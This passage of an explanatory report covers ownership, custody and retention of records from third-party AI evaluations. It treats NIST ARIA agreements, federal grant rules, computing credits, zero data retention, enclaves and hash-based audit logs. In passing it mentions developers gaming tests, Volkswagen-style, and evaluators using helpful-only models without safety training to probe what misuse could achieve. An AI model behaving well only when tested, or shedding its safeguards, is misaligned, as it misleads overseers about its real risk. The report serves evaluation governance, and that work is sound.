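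### NIST's ARIA agreement

ARIA, the NIST programme behind the pilot, uses a *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data* that mostly sets out what each side may release and does not assign the transcripts to anyone. A developer that submits a chatbot keeps it on its own servers and sends NIST connecting software and access credentials, which remain proprietary. The chatbot's replies are "non-proprietary data" from the start.

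Under the agreement, the "evaluation logs" contain the chatbots' replies and whatever the users typed. The "results" consist of the logs, the assessors' judgements and scores, and the users' questionnaires. NIST may publish the results in anonymised form and share them with other developers in the programme. A developer that records its own copy of the logs may publish its chatbot's replies after the project ends, but not what the users typed.

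Either party can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but NIST may keep using replies the chatbot has already produced. A developer therefore cannot withdraw an embarrassing result by ending the agreement. An evaluator with a licence back would benefit from a similar term, since its permission might otherwise end with the contract.

These terms would be hard to apply to tests of dangerous abilities. ARIA's scenarios involve television spoilers, meal planning and travel, and NIST says it will not use the tests for oversight or certification. A developer would be unlikely to agree in advance that an unreleased model's advice on biology was non-proprietary, and publishing that advice could itself be dangerous. However, a private evaluator could separately ask for the right to keep using past results, since that right does not depend on publishing the transcripts.

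The agreement remains in force until 1 February 2027. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, updated in July 2026, list a working group that will support ARIA. NIST has since opened another programme, AITE, in which data owners supply private test sets and developers supply models. The ARIA pilot's example results appeared under names such as "Application A", but NIST says in its *AITE Overview* that it will post every AITE result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model. According to the *AITE FAQ*, NIST will protect the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a federal category for sensitive records. Participants also sign an agreement, and the overview leaves any ownership terms to that agreement.

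### Federal contracts and research agreements

When a US agency pays a private evaluator, by default both can use and publish the resulting data without a licence from the other. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data-General* (2014), a standard clause in federal contracts, gives the government "unlimited rights" in data the contractor first produces under the contract. The government can use the data, publish them and let others do the same. The contractor may also use and publish them unless the law or another term of the contract prevents it.

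The contractor can claim copyright in a journal article based on the data without asking, but needs written permission for most other material. It must also obtain the necessary rights from its subcontractors. If a subcontractor, such as a university laboratory, refused to grant those rights, the contractor would have to tell the agency and could not award the subcontract without written authorisation.

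The clause is risky for an evaluator whose transcripts contain private test questions. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government gets unlimited rights to material delivered without a restrictive marking. The contractor normally has six months to ask to add a missing marking, and can do so only if the government has not already disclosed the material without restriction. An evaluator that developed its questions with its own money may be able to withhold them, but it has to identify what it is withholding. This exception does not cover data it first produced under the contract.

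This version of the clause was in force in March 2026, while the government was rewriting its purchasing rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* keeps the provisions on basic data rights. The law firm PilieroMazza notes that a stricter clause for "special works" also remains, though the rules no longer prescribe it. Under that clause, a contractor generally needs permission to publish what it produces, so an evaluator should check which clause its contract contains.

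In the US, a federal laboratory and an outside party such as a company can do joint research under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. CRE, a group that campaigns on federal regulation, quotes the statute's ban on disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from the company. The full statute appears in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*. The agency can also protect the results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential coming from the company. A developer can therefore keep some results out of public-records requests for a time without owning them. ARIA's terms rule this out for chatbot replies, which the developer has agreed are non-proprietary.

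Members of NIST's AI Consortium sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST sent amendments to existing members in 2026, so older copies of the agreement may not reflect its current terms.

Less is public about the agreements that cover the most advanced models, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests before release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The announcement covers information-sharing and classified testing, but not who owns the results. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the original terms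 may no longer apply.

An earlier arrangement gave developers more control over who saw their results. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing, agreed to develop evaluations with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Developers could have their models tested at Scale and then decide whether to share the results with the government.

Copyright law partly settles who owns government reports. Reports that US federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States. Reports by the UK institute's civil servants normally fall under Crown copyright, which belongs to the state. In both countries, the transcripts behind a report can still be subject to a private agreement with the developer.

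### What participants can still demand

Some transcripts contain personal data, and the people concerned keep their rights whoever owns the file. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data needs a lawful basis. People can ask to see their data or have it corrected or erased, though researchers may refuse to erase data if this would seriously impair the study. A contract between a developer and an evaluator cannot remove these rights. In the United States, participants depend more on the consent form, state law and ethics review. NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025), for example, records a review by the agency's Research Protections Office.

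The ARIA agreement can leave participants unprotected, although its terms otherwise work well. Its title limits it to "non-human or animal data", yet the logs contain what human users typed. In the meal-planning test, NIST asked people to share their own dietary restrictions with the chatbot, and some answers could reveal a medical condition. NIST's contractors must remove personal information before passing the logs to the agency, but the anonymisation clause does not cover the developer's own copy. The developer may not publish what users typed, but the agreement does not expressly stop it from training a later model on their messages.

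Anonymisation can also remove information that researchers need. A participant's remark about having worked in a hospital laboratory could identify them, but it could also explain why they succeeded at a task meant for novices. Deleting the remark would protect the participant but make the result harder to check. Replacing it with a coded version, such as "some laboratory experience", would preserve most of the evidence.

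### The results in the invented study

In the hypothetical uplift study, the service contract would not assign ownership of the scores to anyone. The developer could use them in its release decision, and the evaluator, laboratory and funder could use them in their own work, subject to the publication terms.

The evaluator would keep whatever rights exist in the transcripts and in its analysis. The developer would receive a licence to study its model's failures, but the contract's ban on training would also cover the transcripts. The laboratory could compare the model's advice with what the novices did and write an academic paper about it. Its graders would sign a short agreement letting the evaluator use their annotations. If the evaluator closed, it could transfer its rights to another organisation that accepted the same restrictions.

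The developer might insist that the evaluator assign ownership to it, particularly if the model is unreleased. The evaluator could assign the transcripts but keep its analysis code. In return, it would need an irrevocable licence to use the transcripts that expressly covered comparisons with other models and paid evaluations, and that could be transferred to a successor. On these terms, the evaluator would lose little by giving up formal ownership.

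The assignment would exclude the participants' identities, skills and test records. The laboratory would give each participant a code and keep the list linking codes to names. The thirty people using the model would log in under their codes, and staff would ask them not to type personal details. The developer would promise not to try to identify them.

The consent form would explain that the developer's computers process every message, and would set a deadline for participants to withdraw their data. If someone withdrew in time, the laboratory would tell the evaluator and the developer which participant code to delete. After the deadline, the person's result would stay in the group averages, but they would keep any legal right to have their record erased. The funder would normally receive only the averages, and could see an individual's record only for a purpose described in the consent form.

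## Who owns equipment, computing credits and other sponsor-funded resources

The parties can each keep a copy of a transcript, but they cannot copy equipment such as an incubator. An evaluation may also need servers, laptops, computing credits or a specially modified copy of the model. Whoever pays for these resources does not necessarily own them. A charity that buys an evaluator a server may have no claim on it after the grant ends, and a developer that supplies credits may be able to cancel them halfway through a study.

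A sponsor can give the evaluator an item, or the money to buy it, outright. The evaluator may then sell the item or use it to test another company's model. The sponsor can also attach conditions, such as requiring the evaluator to use the item for research and pay back part of the price if the item is sold. Some sponsors keep ownership of whatever they fund, and the evaluator looks after it until the project ends. A lender also keeps ownership, but usually lends something it already has, such as a company laptop, and may be able to recall it early. If the agreement doesn't mention ownership, an evaluator that bought the item in its own name will normally own it.

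### The US federal grant rule

Federal grants have unusually detailed terms on buying equipment, set out in section 200.313 of the US grant rules (eCFR, *Post Federal Award Requirements*). The evaluator gets "conditional title", meaning that the agency withholds clear title until the evaluator has met the grant's conditions. The agency can give up its interest entirely only if a statute allows it. One statute allows this for universities and for non-profits whose main purpose is scientific research, so some evaluators might qualify.

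The evaluator must use the equipment for the original project for as long as the project needs it, even if the federal funding ends. During that time, it cannot sell the equipment or use it as loan collateral without approval. It must let other federally funded projects use the equipment when this would not interfere with the original project, and it may use the equipment for private work under the same condition. For example, an evaluator could run a developer's paid test on a federally funded server, but it could not charge less than a private company would for a similar service.

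The evaluator must also record each item's serial number, cost, location and condition, and the share of the cost paid with federal funds. It must check the equipment against these records at least every two years, investigate any loss or theft, and insure the equipment as it does its own.

According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the rule defines equipment as an item that lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or the recipient's own accounting threshold if that is lower. A $3,000 laptop would normally count as a supply. The government has a claim on leftover supplies only if they are unused and worth more than $10,000 in total, so the evaluator could keep a used laptop without paying anything.

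The other use applies when the evaluator no longer needs an item. If its market value is then $10,000 or less, the evaluator can keep or sell it and owes the agency nothing. The equipment threshold was $5,000 before the 2024 revision, as Northern Arizona University's *Specific updates to Uniform Guidance* notes, and the $10,000 figure was still in force in July 2026. Individual agencies may have stricter terms. The Energy Department's rule, in eCFR's *Real property and equipment*, still used $5,000 in August 2026 for purchases that need advance approval.

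These rules could change soon. The White House budget office (OMB) proposed a rewrite in May 2026 in *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). A law signed on 2 September blocks it until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign page from a biologists' association that opposes the rewrite, warns that some agencies are already adopting parts of it in their own policies. The proposal would make it easier for agencies to end grants early. Under the current rule, an evaluator whose grant ended early could still continue the project on the equipment it had bought.

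### Selling an instrument

Suppose an evaluator bought a laboratory instrument with 60 per cent federal money and 40 per cent of its own. It no longer needs the instrument for this project or any other federally supported work, and the instrument is now worth $20,000. The agency's share is the percentage it contributed multiplied by the current value or the sale price:

$$0.60 \times \$20{,}000 = \$12{,}000.$$

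The evaluator has several options, subject to any instructions from the agency.

| What the evaluator does | What the agency gets | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the instrument for $20,000 | $12,000, or $11,000 if it allows $1,000 for selling costs | $8,000 or $9,000 |
| Keeps the instrument | $12,000 from the evaluator | The instrument, with no further debt to the agency |
| Transfers it to the government or an eligible third party | Control over where the instrument goes | $8,000 in compensation |

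The original price is used only to work out each party's percentage. If the instrument cost $50,000 and the agency contributed $30,000, the agency's share is 60 percent. When the instrument is worth $20,000, the agency gets back $12,000, so it shares the loss in value. The agency can also agree in the grant that the evaluator may keep equipment without paying. If the evaluator asks for instructions and gets no reply within 120 days, it may keep or sell the instrument, but it still owes the agency its share.

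Because of the $10,000 threshold, an evaluator can keep less money from selling a more valuable instrument. An evaluator with a 40 per cent share keeps all the money if it sells an instrument for its market value of $10,000, but only $8,000 if it sells one for $20,000. It would need a price of $25,000 to keep $10,000. This gives it a reason to wait while the instrument loses value, or to accept a low valuation. To prevent cheap sales, the rule requires procedures that get the highest possible return. A private funder that wanted similar terms could avoid the problem by claiming its percentage only on the value above $10,000. On the $20,000 sale, it would receive 60 per cent of $10,000, or $6,000.

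### Contracts and other funders

The evaluator keeps less under a government contract. Under the standard property clause in federal contracts, the government owns anything it supplies. If the government reimburses the evaluator's costs, it usually also owns equipment the evaluator buys and charges directly to the contract. The evaluator can normally use this property only for that contract, and must return or dispose of it as the government directs. If the instrument in the example had been government property, the evaluator would have had no share of the $20,000.

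A federal grant can involve government-owned property too. The recipient then sends the agency a list of the property every year and asks what to do with it when the project ends.

In the UK, the standard terms of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, have generally made the university or institute that receives the grant the owner of the equipment. If the project stopped needing the equipment during the grant, the funder could claim the proceeds of a sale. Charities set their own terms, so an evaluator with several charitable funders could have different obligations for each machine. An evaluator that combines charitable and federal money for one purchase should record the percentage from each source when it buys the item, because it may need those figures years later.

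### Laptops, servers and modified models

The contract excerpts OpenAI has published contain no terms on equipment, loaned devices or credits. They include no AI-specific counterpart to the federal rule, so an evaluator has to rely on general law and whatever terms it negotiates privately.

A developer might lend an evaluator a laptop so that confidential documents stay on a machine the developer controls. The developer may be able to lock, monitor or erase the laptop remotely. That protects its secrets if someone steals the laptop, but it also means the evaluator shouldn't keep its only copy of anything there, including notes that criticise the developer.

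An evaluator that owns its servers has more freedom, especially when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or retrain the model without further access from the developer, but getting that hardware can be a serious obstacle. OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss, and retrained the model to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make it. The company asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major developers had the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

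The weights of most advanced models stay on the developer's servers, but evaluators may need a modified version. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to learn what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards. OpenAI sometimes provides "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, including harmful ones. The evaluator gets permission to use such a version, but a developer would be reckless to hand over its weights without very strong security.

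Some evaluators need to fine-tune a model themselves, which means giving it additional training. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that ARC, the organisation where METR began, would have had to test the final version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. Such fine-tuning combines the evaluator's training data with the developer's model, so the contract should specify who may use the resulting model and when the developer will delete it. If the developer deletes it before publication, the evaluator cannot repeat a run that someone questions.

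### Why credits give the developer leverage

A computing credit is an account balance that the evaluator can spend on running a model. Unlike equipment, it keeps its value only if the provider continues to honour it. The evaluator generally cannot sell its credits or use them with another developer.

An evaluator that loses its credits can pay the normal price to keep testing a model already on sale, if it has the money and the developer still accepts it as a customer. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, however much the evaluator can pay. Credits can suddenly become useless if the developer withdraws access, so the most useful promise is continued access to a named version of the model, with enough credits to finish the agreed tests.

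METR worked without this kind of promise in its early years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had provided access and credits for informal tests, but that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. METR considered these important for testing new models and improving its methods.

Developers need some power to withdraw access, because they may discover that someone has stolen the evaluator's password or that a model is more dangerous than they thought. A contract could allow suspension for security reasons while requiring the developer to explain the decision and restore access once it has fixed the problem. The evaluator should also be free to disclose the interruption, since otherwise a developer could end a test that was going badly without readers finding out.

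### How evaluators handle payment

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept developers' money. METR takes no payment for assessing the risks of advanced models, including when it reviews developers' own assessments. It is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot resolve. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments but accepts no funding for others, and says in each public report which applies.

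Like OpenAI, SecureBio rules out payment that depends on the results. This is an essential minimum, since an evaluator with a bonus for reassuring findings would have little credibility. But a fixed payment agreed in advance protects the current test better than the next one, because the developer can still choose someone else next time or let the credits run out.

Evaluators that refuse payment still depend partly on developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, and METR has used them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, who founded METR, acknowledges that free access gives it conflicting incentives. Several companies provide this access continuously, even when METR is not testing their models, so losing it could disrupt much more than one evaluation. METR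 also accepts donations from developers' employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and requires that such donations make up less than half of its funding.

METR's policy still seems better than taking fees as well as credits, at least for an organisation that can raise enough from donors. For others, refusing all developer money could mean doing fewer tests or none. Readers could judge the remaining dependence on developers more easily if evaluators published the approximate value of their credits. Federal grant rules already impose a similar requirement on recipients, who must document the fair market value of any donated goods or services they count towards their share of a project's costs.

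### Data on equipment that leaves

Selling a server does not transfer ownership of the transcripts on it, but the buyer gets custody of them if nobody erases the disks. Laboratory instruments can also store results and users' names. The federal equipment rule does not specifically require recipients to erase data before a sale. However, a separate section requires them to take reasonable cybersecurity measures to protect personal and other sensitive information, and selling equipment with that information still on it would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

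Ordinary deletion often removes only the computer's reference to a file, so a buyer may be able to recover the contents. NIST guidance distinguishes overwriting data, using stronger methods that defeat laboratory recovery, and physically destroying the disk. If the evaluator encrypted the disk from the start, it can also destroy the encryption key, which leaves the data unreadable.

Before erasing or returning equipment, the evaluator should copy any records it has to keep. Under a federal grant, the government has a right to obtain and publish the data produced, which it cannot do if the evaluator has erased the only copy. A loaned laptop needs extra care because the lender will receive whatever is still on it. The loan agreement could let the evaluator remove its own notes before returning the laptop, and let the developer check that the evaluator has not also taken the developer's confidential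 files.

### Equipment and credits in the invented study

The funder of the hypothetical uplift study is a charity, so the federal rule does not apply, but the parties could adopt parts of it. The university laboratory would own the incubator, since it has to house, maintain and insure it. The grant would require the laboratory to keep the incubator in charitable research and give the evaluator priority to use it for follow-up studies. If the laboratory no longer needed it, the evaluator could take it for another charitable project. If the laboratory sold it instead, the funder's share of the proceeds would go to similar research. Before transferring or selling the incubator, the laboratory would copy any records stored on it and then erase them from the machine.

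The developer would commit its credits before the laboratory assigned anyone to a group. If each of the thirty people using the model had ten sessions, the study would need credits for 300 sessions, plus a 20 per cent reserve for another 60 in case of technical failures. The credits would work only for the agreed tests and would remain valid until the evaluator had finished any repeat runs. The developer would tell the funder what the credits were worth, based on the price of its most similar model on sale.

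If the developer withdrew access after only fifteen of the thirty had finished, the laboratory could still compare them with the thirty people using internet search. Assuming that results vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the comparison would grow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/15+1/30}{1/30+1/30}} \approx 1.22.$$

The estimate would be about 22 per cent less precise, which could make a clear finding uncertain. The developer might also have seen from the participants' messages how well they were doing. The contract would therefore allow the developer to suspend access only for a security emergency, and the evaluator would report the date and reason for any interruption.

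## Who holds the records, and for how long

Ownership clauses don't settle who has custody of the records. In practice, the party with custody decides whether anyone can still check a result a year later.

### Four places to keep a transcript

In the hypothetical uplift study, the transcript of one novice's afternoon with the model could be stored on the developer's servers, on the evaluator's servers, in a controlled room at the developer's offices, or with an escrow holder, a neutral third party that releases material only under agreed conditions.

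When the transcript is stored on the developer's servers, the developer's administrators can read, copy, alter and delete it. The evaluator can do only what its login allows, usually reading and perhaps downloading. This arrangement requires the least extra setup, since the messages pass through the developer's computers anyway, and it keeps an unreleased model's replies from spreading. It is also the weakest arrangement for an outside check, because the developer controls the evidence about its own model.

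If the records are on the evaluator's servers, the evaluator's administrators can read and change them. A cloud company's staff may be able to do so too, unless the evaluator encrypts the files and keeps the key. The developer can read only what the evaluator sends it, unless the developer's own service also stored the session. In that case there are two copies, and comparing them could reveal a change that either party made to its own.

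In a controlled room, evaluators read the transcript on the developer's machines, typically without an internet connection. They cannot copy it, and the developer's staff check anything they want to take out. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site testing because it gives the most control over sensitive material, although they think governments' fear of espionage makes international inspections unworkable for now. Their main concern is protecting the model. The room keeps evidence no safer than the developer's servers do, since the same administrators can alter or delete the transcript. Evaluators may also be unable to take their notes out.

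Escrow is already common in the software business. A supplier deposits its source code with an escrow company, which releases the code to customers if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. An evaluator could deposit an encrypted transcript and give the key to someone else. The escrow company could then lose or destroy the transcript, but couldn't read it or alter it convincingly.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a more active form of escrow, in which a neutral intermediary sees the whole evaluation and gives each side the information it needs. They expect developers to resist giving up that much control. An escrow holder that cannot read its deposits is easier to accept, but it can't confirm that they contain what the evaluator claims. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published do not mention escrow.

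| Where the transcript is | If the holder is dishonest | If attackers break in | If the holder closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | It can remove or edit an embarrassing transcript | They get the transcript, and perhaps far more valuable files | The evaluator loses the record unless it made a copy |
| Evaluator's servers | It can drop runs that don't fit its conclusion | They get the test questions and an unreleased model's replies together | The files may disappear or pass to a creditor |
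| Controlled room | The developer can show an edited file, and the evaluator has no copy to compare | They have to get past the developer's own security | The evaluator may lose its notes as well as the transcript |
| Escrow holder | It can withhold or destroy the file | They get an encrypted file without the key | The parties need notice so that they can move the file |

Having two parties with opposing interests each keep a copy of the records would prevent most of these failures. But it would also give attackers two places to steal from, and each party already worries about how the other will handle its secrets.

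### What each side fears

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report that drew on 39 experts, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven risks that worry developers about giving outsiders access. Some involve a deliberate attack, such as stealing the model, rebuilding its abilities or getting around its safeguards. Others need only carelessness: accidental exposure, a stolen password, or access that continues after the test ends. Tlaie and Farrell's examples range from someone accidentally posting an access key in public to a government-backed group breaking into the evaluator's systems.

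A transcript from a test of safeguards may show exactly which attack worked, although transcripts are less valuable to a thief than the model's weights.

Evaluators fear that a developer will store their test material and use it to train or tune its model. A leak of questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons could also be dangerous in itself. Even a developer that never sees the questions could benefit from knowing the methods. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering position and speed, and ran their emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need software to recognise a test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the model throughout.

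There is a reasonable case for letting developers see more. After reading an audit report by ARC, METR's predecessor, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped ARC find worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they propose giving evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew.

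This approach seems better while a test is running. Afterwards, the developer has a stronger claim to see the transcripts, because it may need them to fix what went wrong. An evaluator could withhold them until the scores are final and then release those that don't reveal questions it plans to reuse.

### Zero data retention

Most evaluators send prompts to a model through the developer's API. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses, including an evaluator's test questions, for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse, or longer in some cases, such as when the law requires it. Some features also store data separately to complete a task. OpenAI promises not to train on API data unless the customer opts in.

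Under zero data retention, the developer promises not to store prompts and outputs. OpenAI's customers need its approval for this. When Bucknall and colleagues were writing in early 2025, it was unclear whether developers offered it to outside evaluators. OpenAI later disclosed that it had done so for tests of GPT-5 "where needed", but did not specify which evaluators received it. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, requires a zero data retention agreement from every provider whose model it tests.

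It is very difficult to verify that a developer is keeping this promise, because a service that secretly stores prompts returns the same replies as one that deletes them all. The evaluator can ask for written confirmation of which accounts and features the promise covers. An independent security auditor could inspect the settings, but might still miss a copy in a backup or a debugging log. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that lets an operator prove it is not logging requests.

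The only sure way to keep questions off a developer's servers is not to send them. ARC Prize bans internet access during tests on its fully private puzzles, so models available only through an API, such as Claude, cannot take part. This protects the puzzles very well, but it means they can't be used to test most of the strongest models.

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) lets developers that sign it store results from independent evaluators who test models already on the market, but only to assess and reduce serious risks from the model. These developers may not train on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluator's permission. This will be easier for developers to accept than zero data retention, but just as hard for evaluators to verify.

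Developers have a good reason to want some records, because a prompt that looks harmless alone may be part of a series that would reveal an attack. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find such patterns without keeping the text. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* describes it as returning "limited safety signals" to OpenAI, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with the customer's keys. This could suit evaluators of dangerous abilities, whose prompts often look like real misuse. They would first want to know what the signals contain, since even a label such as "virology" would reveal something about the test to the developer.

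Zero data retention also weakens the evidence, because the developer has no independent copy to compare with the evaluator's transcript. A developer that believes an evaluator has edited a transcript would have no way to prove it.

### Secure enclaves and their limits

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's operator should not be able to see into. In principle, it lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

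The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect its code. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement identifying the exact program loaded. After both sides check this statement, the developer sends a key that unlocks the model's weights inside the enclave, and the evaluator sends one that unlocks the questions. The program runs the test and releases only what the parties agreed, such as a score for the developer and an encrypted transcript for the evaluator.

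The early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could only run a benchmark, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical way to protect each side's data, but in March 2025 they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Model size is less of a concern now, because Nvidia sells graphics chips with an enclave mode and researchers have run models of that size on them. It would be considerably harder to run a developer's largest model across many chips for an evaluator who needs to trust the whole system.

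In 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors using a cheap device attached to the memory. The attacker has to open up the server, which the developer in an AI evaluation can often do. Enclaves are also less useful for testing agents that browse the web or operate other computers, because much of what those agents do happens outside the enclave.

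Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust a chip, because data stays encrypted during calculations, but Tlaie and Farrell judge it far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove that a reported score is correct without revealing the model. However, the versions Bucknall and colleagues reviewed assume that the developer can see the whole test, so they protect only the model. For most evaluations of unreleased models, contracts and zero data retention are still the practical options.

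### How to make custody checkable

Whoever holds the transcripts, the other parties need a way to tell if one is missing or has been changed. The simplest tool is an index of every run, including those that crashed or that the evaluator abandoned. The evaluator should number each run at the start, because an evaluator that numbers runs only after they finish can leave out a bad one without creating a gap in the numbers.

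The index should also record the model version, the time and the person responsible. A time from the evaluator's own computer is weak evidence because an administrator can change the clock, so it helps if another party records when it received the index. A separate access log should show who opened, copied or deleted each file, and people with access to the files must not be able to edit the log.

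Tlaie and Farrell suggest storing such logs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep copies of, so that nobody can change the records without the others noticing. They acknowledge a blockchain could be difficult to scale and to fit into existing systems. For an evaluation with three or four parties, sending each of them a cryptographic hash of the logs would achieve much the same result with far less work.

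A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and with a modern standard such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A grader in the uplift study might record the outcome of one procedure in a file containing a single character, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

| Contents of the file | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
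|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce1 |
| 0 | 5feceb66ffc86f38 |
| 1, followed by a line break | 4355a46b19d348dc |

The full hashes have 64 characters. If the grader records a success, the evaluator sends the funder the hash beginning 6b86b273 the same day. If someone later changes the 1 to a 0, the funder can hash the file again, get one beginning 5feceb66 and see that it doesn't match. The last row shows that even an invisible change produces a different hash. The evaluator therefore has to keep the exact original file, because opening it in new software and saving it again could change the hash.

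A real file should contain more than one character. Otherwise the funder could hash both 0 and 1, see which matched, and learn the result early. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this guessing.

The evaluator can list every transcript's hash in the index and send the other parties only the hash of the index. If a transcript were changed later, its hash would no longer match the one in the index, and if the index were changed to fit, it would no longer match the hash the other parties already have. If the evaluator sends a new hash every evening, it has less than a day to alter a record unnoticed.

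A hash lodged with another party proves that a file has not changed since then, but not that the file was true or complete at the time. Hashing the falsified transcripts from the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, would only have shown that nobody changed them afterwards.

A hash also would not expose a run that the evaluator never entered in the index. The developer's billing records can help, since a developer that stores no prompts may still track each account's usage. If the bill shows 312 sessions and the index lists 300, the evaluator has to explain the other 12.

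### How long to keep the records

Few published rules deal specifically with an outside evaluator's transcripts. The closest ones cover developers, recipients of public grants and financial auditors.

| Rule | Records covered | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, evaluations | The developer's description of its evaluations and their results | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
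| EU Code of Practice, serious incidents | The developer's information about the incident | 5 years after the incident or the document, whichever is later |
| US federal grants | The recipient's records of the grant | 3 years after the final financial report |
| US audits of listed companies | The accounting firm's working papers | 7 years after the audit |

The ten-year period covers a description of the evaluations rather than the transcripts. It also applies only to developers that have signed the code and whose models pose what EU law calls "systemic risk". The European Commission describes these as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission could start enforcing the underlying legal duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

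These developers must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. To meet a later request, a developer would need to have kept the transcripts or be able to repeat the test. The Code does not set a period for keeping transcripts.

Five samples are useful for showing a regulator what a test looked like, but they are unlikely to reveal an occasional fault. If 15 of 300 transcripts contain a scoring error, the probability that five random samples include at least one of them is

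$$1-\frac{285}{300}\times\frac{284}{299}\times\frac{283}{298}\times\frac{282}{297}\times\frac{281}{296}\approx 0.23.$$

A reviewer would need more than 50 samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. This is a strong reason to keep every transcript, since nobody knows in advance which will matter. The Code applies similar reasoning to serious incidents. According to its introduction, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, relevant information may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of an incident.

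The Code also requires developers to protect their model documentation from "unintended alterations". That wording covers accidents better than deliberate edits, which are more likely to worry an outsider.

The US grant rule, section 200.334 of the federal regulations, covers financial records, supporting documents and statistical records. An evaluator with a federal grant should assume that this includes the transcripts behind any result it reported. If a lawsuit, claim or audit starts within the three-year retention period, the evaluator must keep the records until the matter is resolved. For records about equipment bought with the grant, the three years start when the evaluator disposes of the equipment.

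The rules for financial auditors are stricter, and they are a better model for AI evaluations. Congress tightened them in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed documents from its audits of the energy company Enron. An auditor must keep its working papers for seven years, including any that contradict its final conclusion. It must assemble a final file within weeks of issuing its report. After that it may add documents but not remove any, and it must record who added each one, when and why. The auditor keeps the papers, so the client cannot delete them.

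AI evaluators could adopt most of this without waiting for a law. Seven years may be too short for a model that stays in use longer, so evaluators could also promise to keep the transcripts for as long as the developer cites the result.

### Deleting sensitive data without losing the evidence

Every stored copy can leak. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators hold as little data as possible and have access only for a limited time. EU data protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but allows longer periods for research with suitable safeguards. Confidentiality agreements often go further and require the recipient to return or destroy the other party's information on request. OpenAI's published excerpts contain no such term, but the unpublished parts may.

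If an evaluator deletes all its records after publishing a report, nobody can correct the report's mistakes. METR, for example, could not have corrected its inflated estimate for GPT-5.4 without the transcripts.

A clause that lets the developer demand that records be destroyed is particularly risky, because the developer could use it while a result is in dispute. The contract could instead let the developer require the evaluator to move sensitive files into escrow. This would preserve the evidence while ending the evaluator's everyday access, which would address most of the security risk. Any dispute about the result should automatically suspend scheduled deletions.

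The evaluator can also keep a working copy that omits the dangerous parts, such as detailed laboratory instructions, and encrypt the full version with a key that takes two people to use. When the retention period ends, destroying every copy of the key makes the full version unreadable, even if an encrypted backup survives.

After deleting a transcript, the evaluator should keep its index entry and record the date, the reason and who approved the deletion. Keeping the hash as well would let the evaluator authenticate any other copy that turned up, but nobody could reconstruct the transcript from it. If a participant has asked for their data to be erased, the evaluator may have to delete the hash too, because EU law can treat it as personal data if it can still be linked to an identifiable person.

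### The records in the invented study

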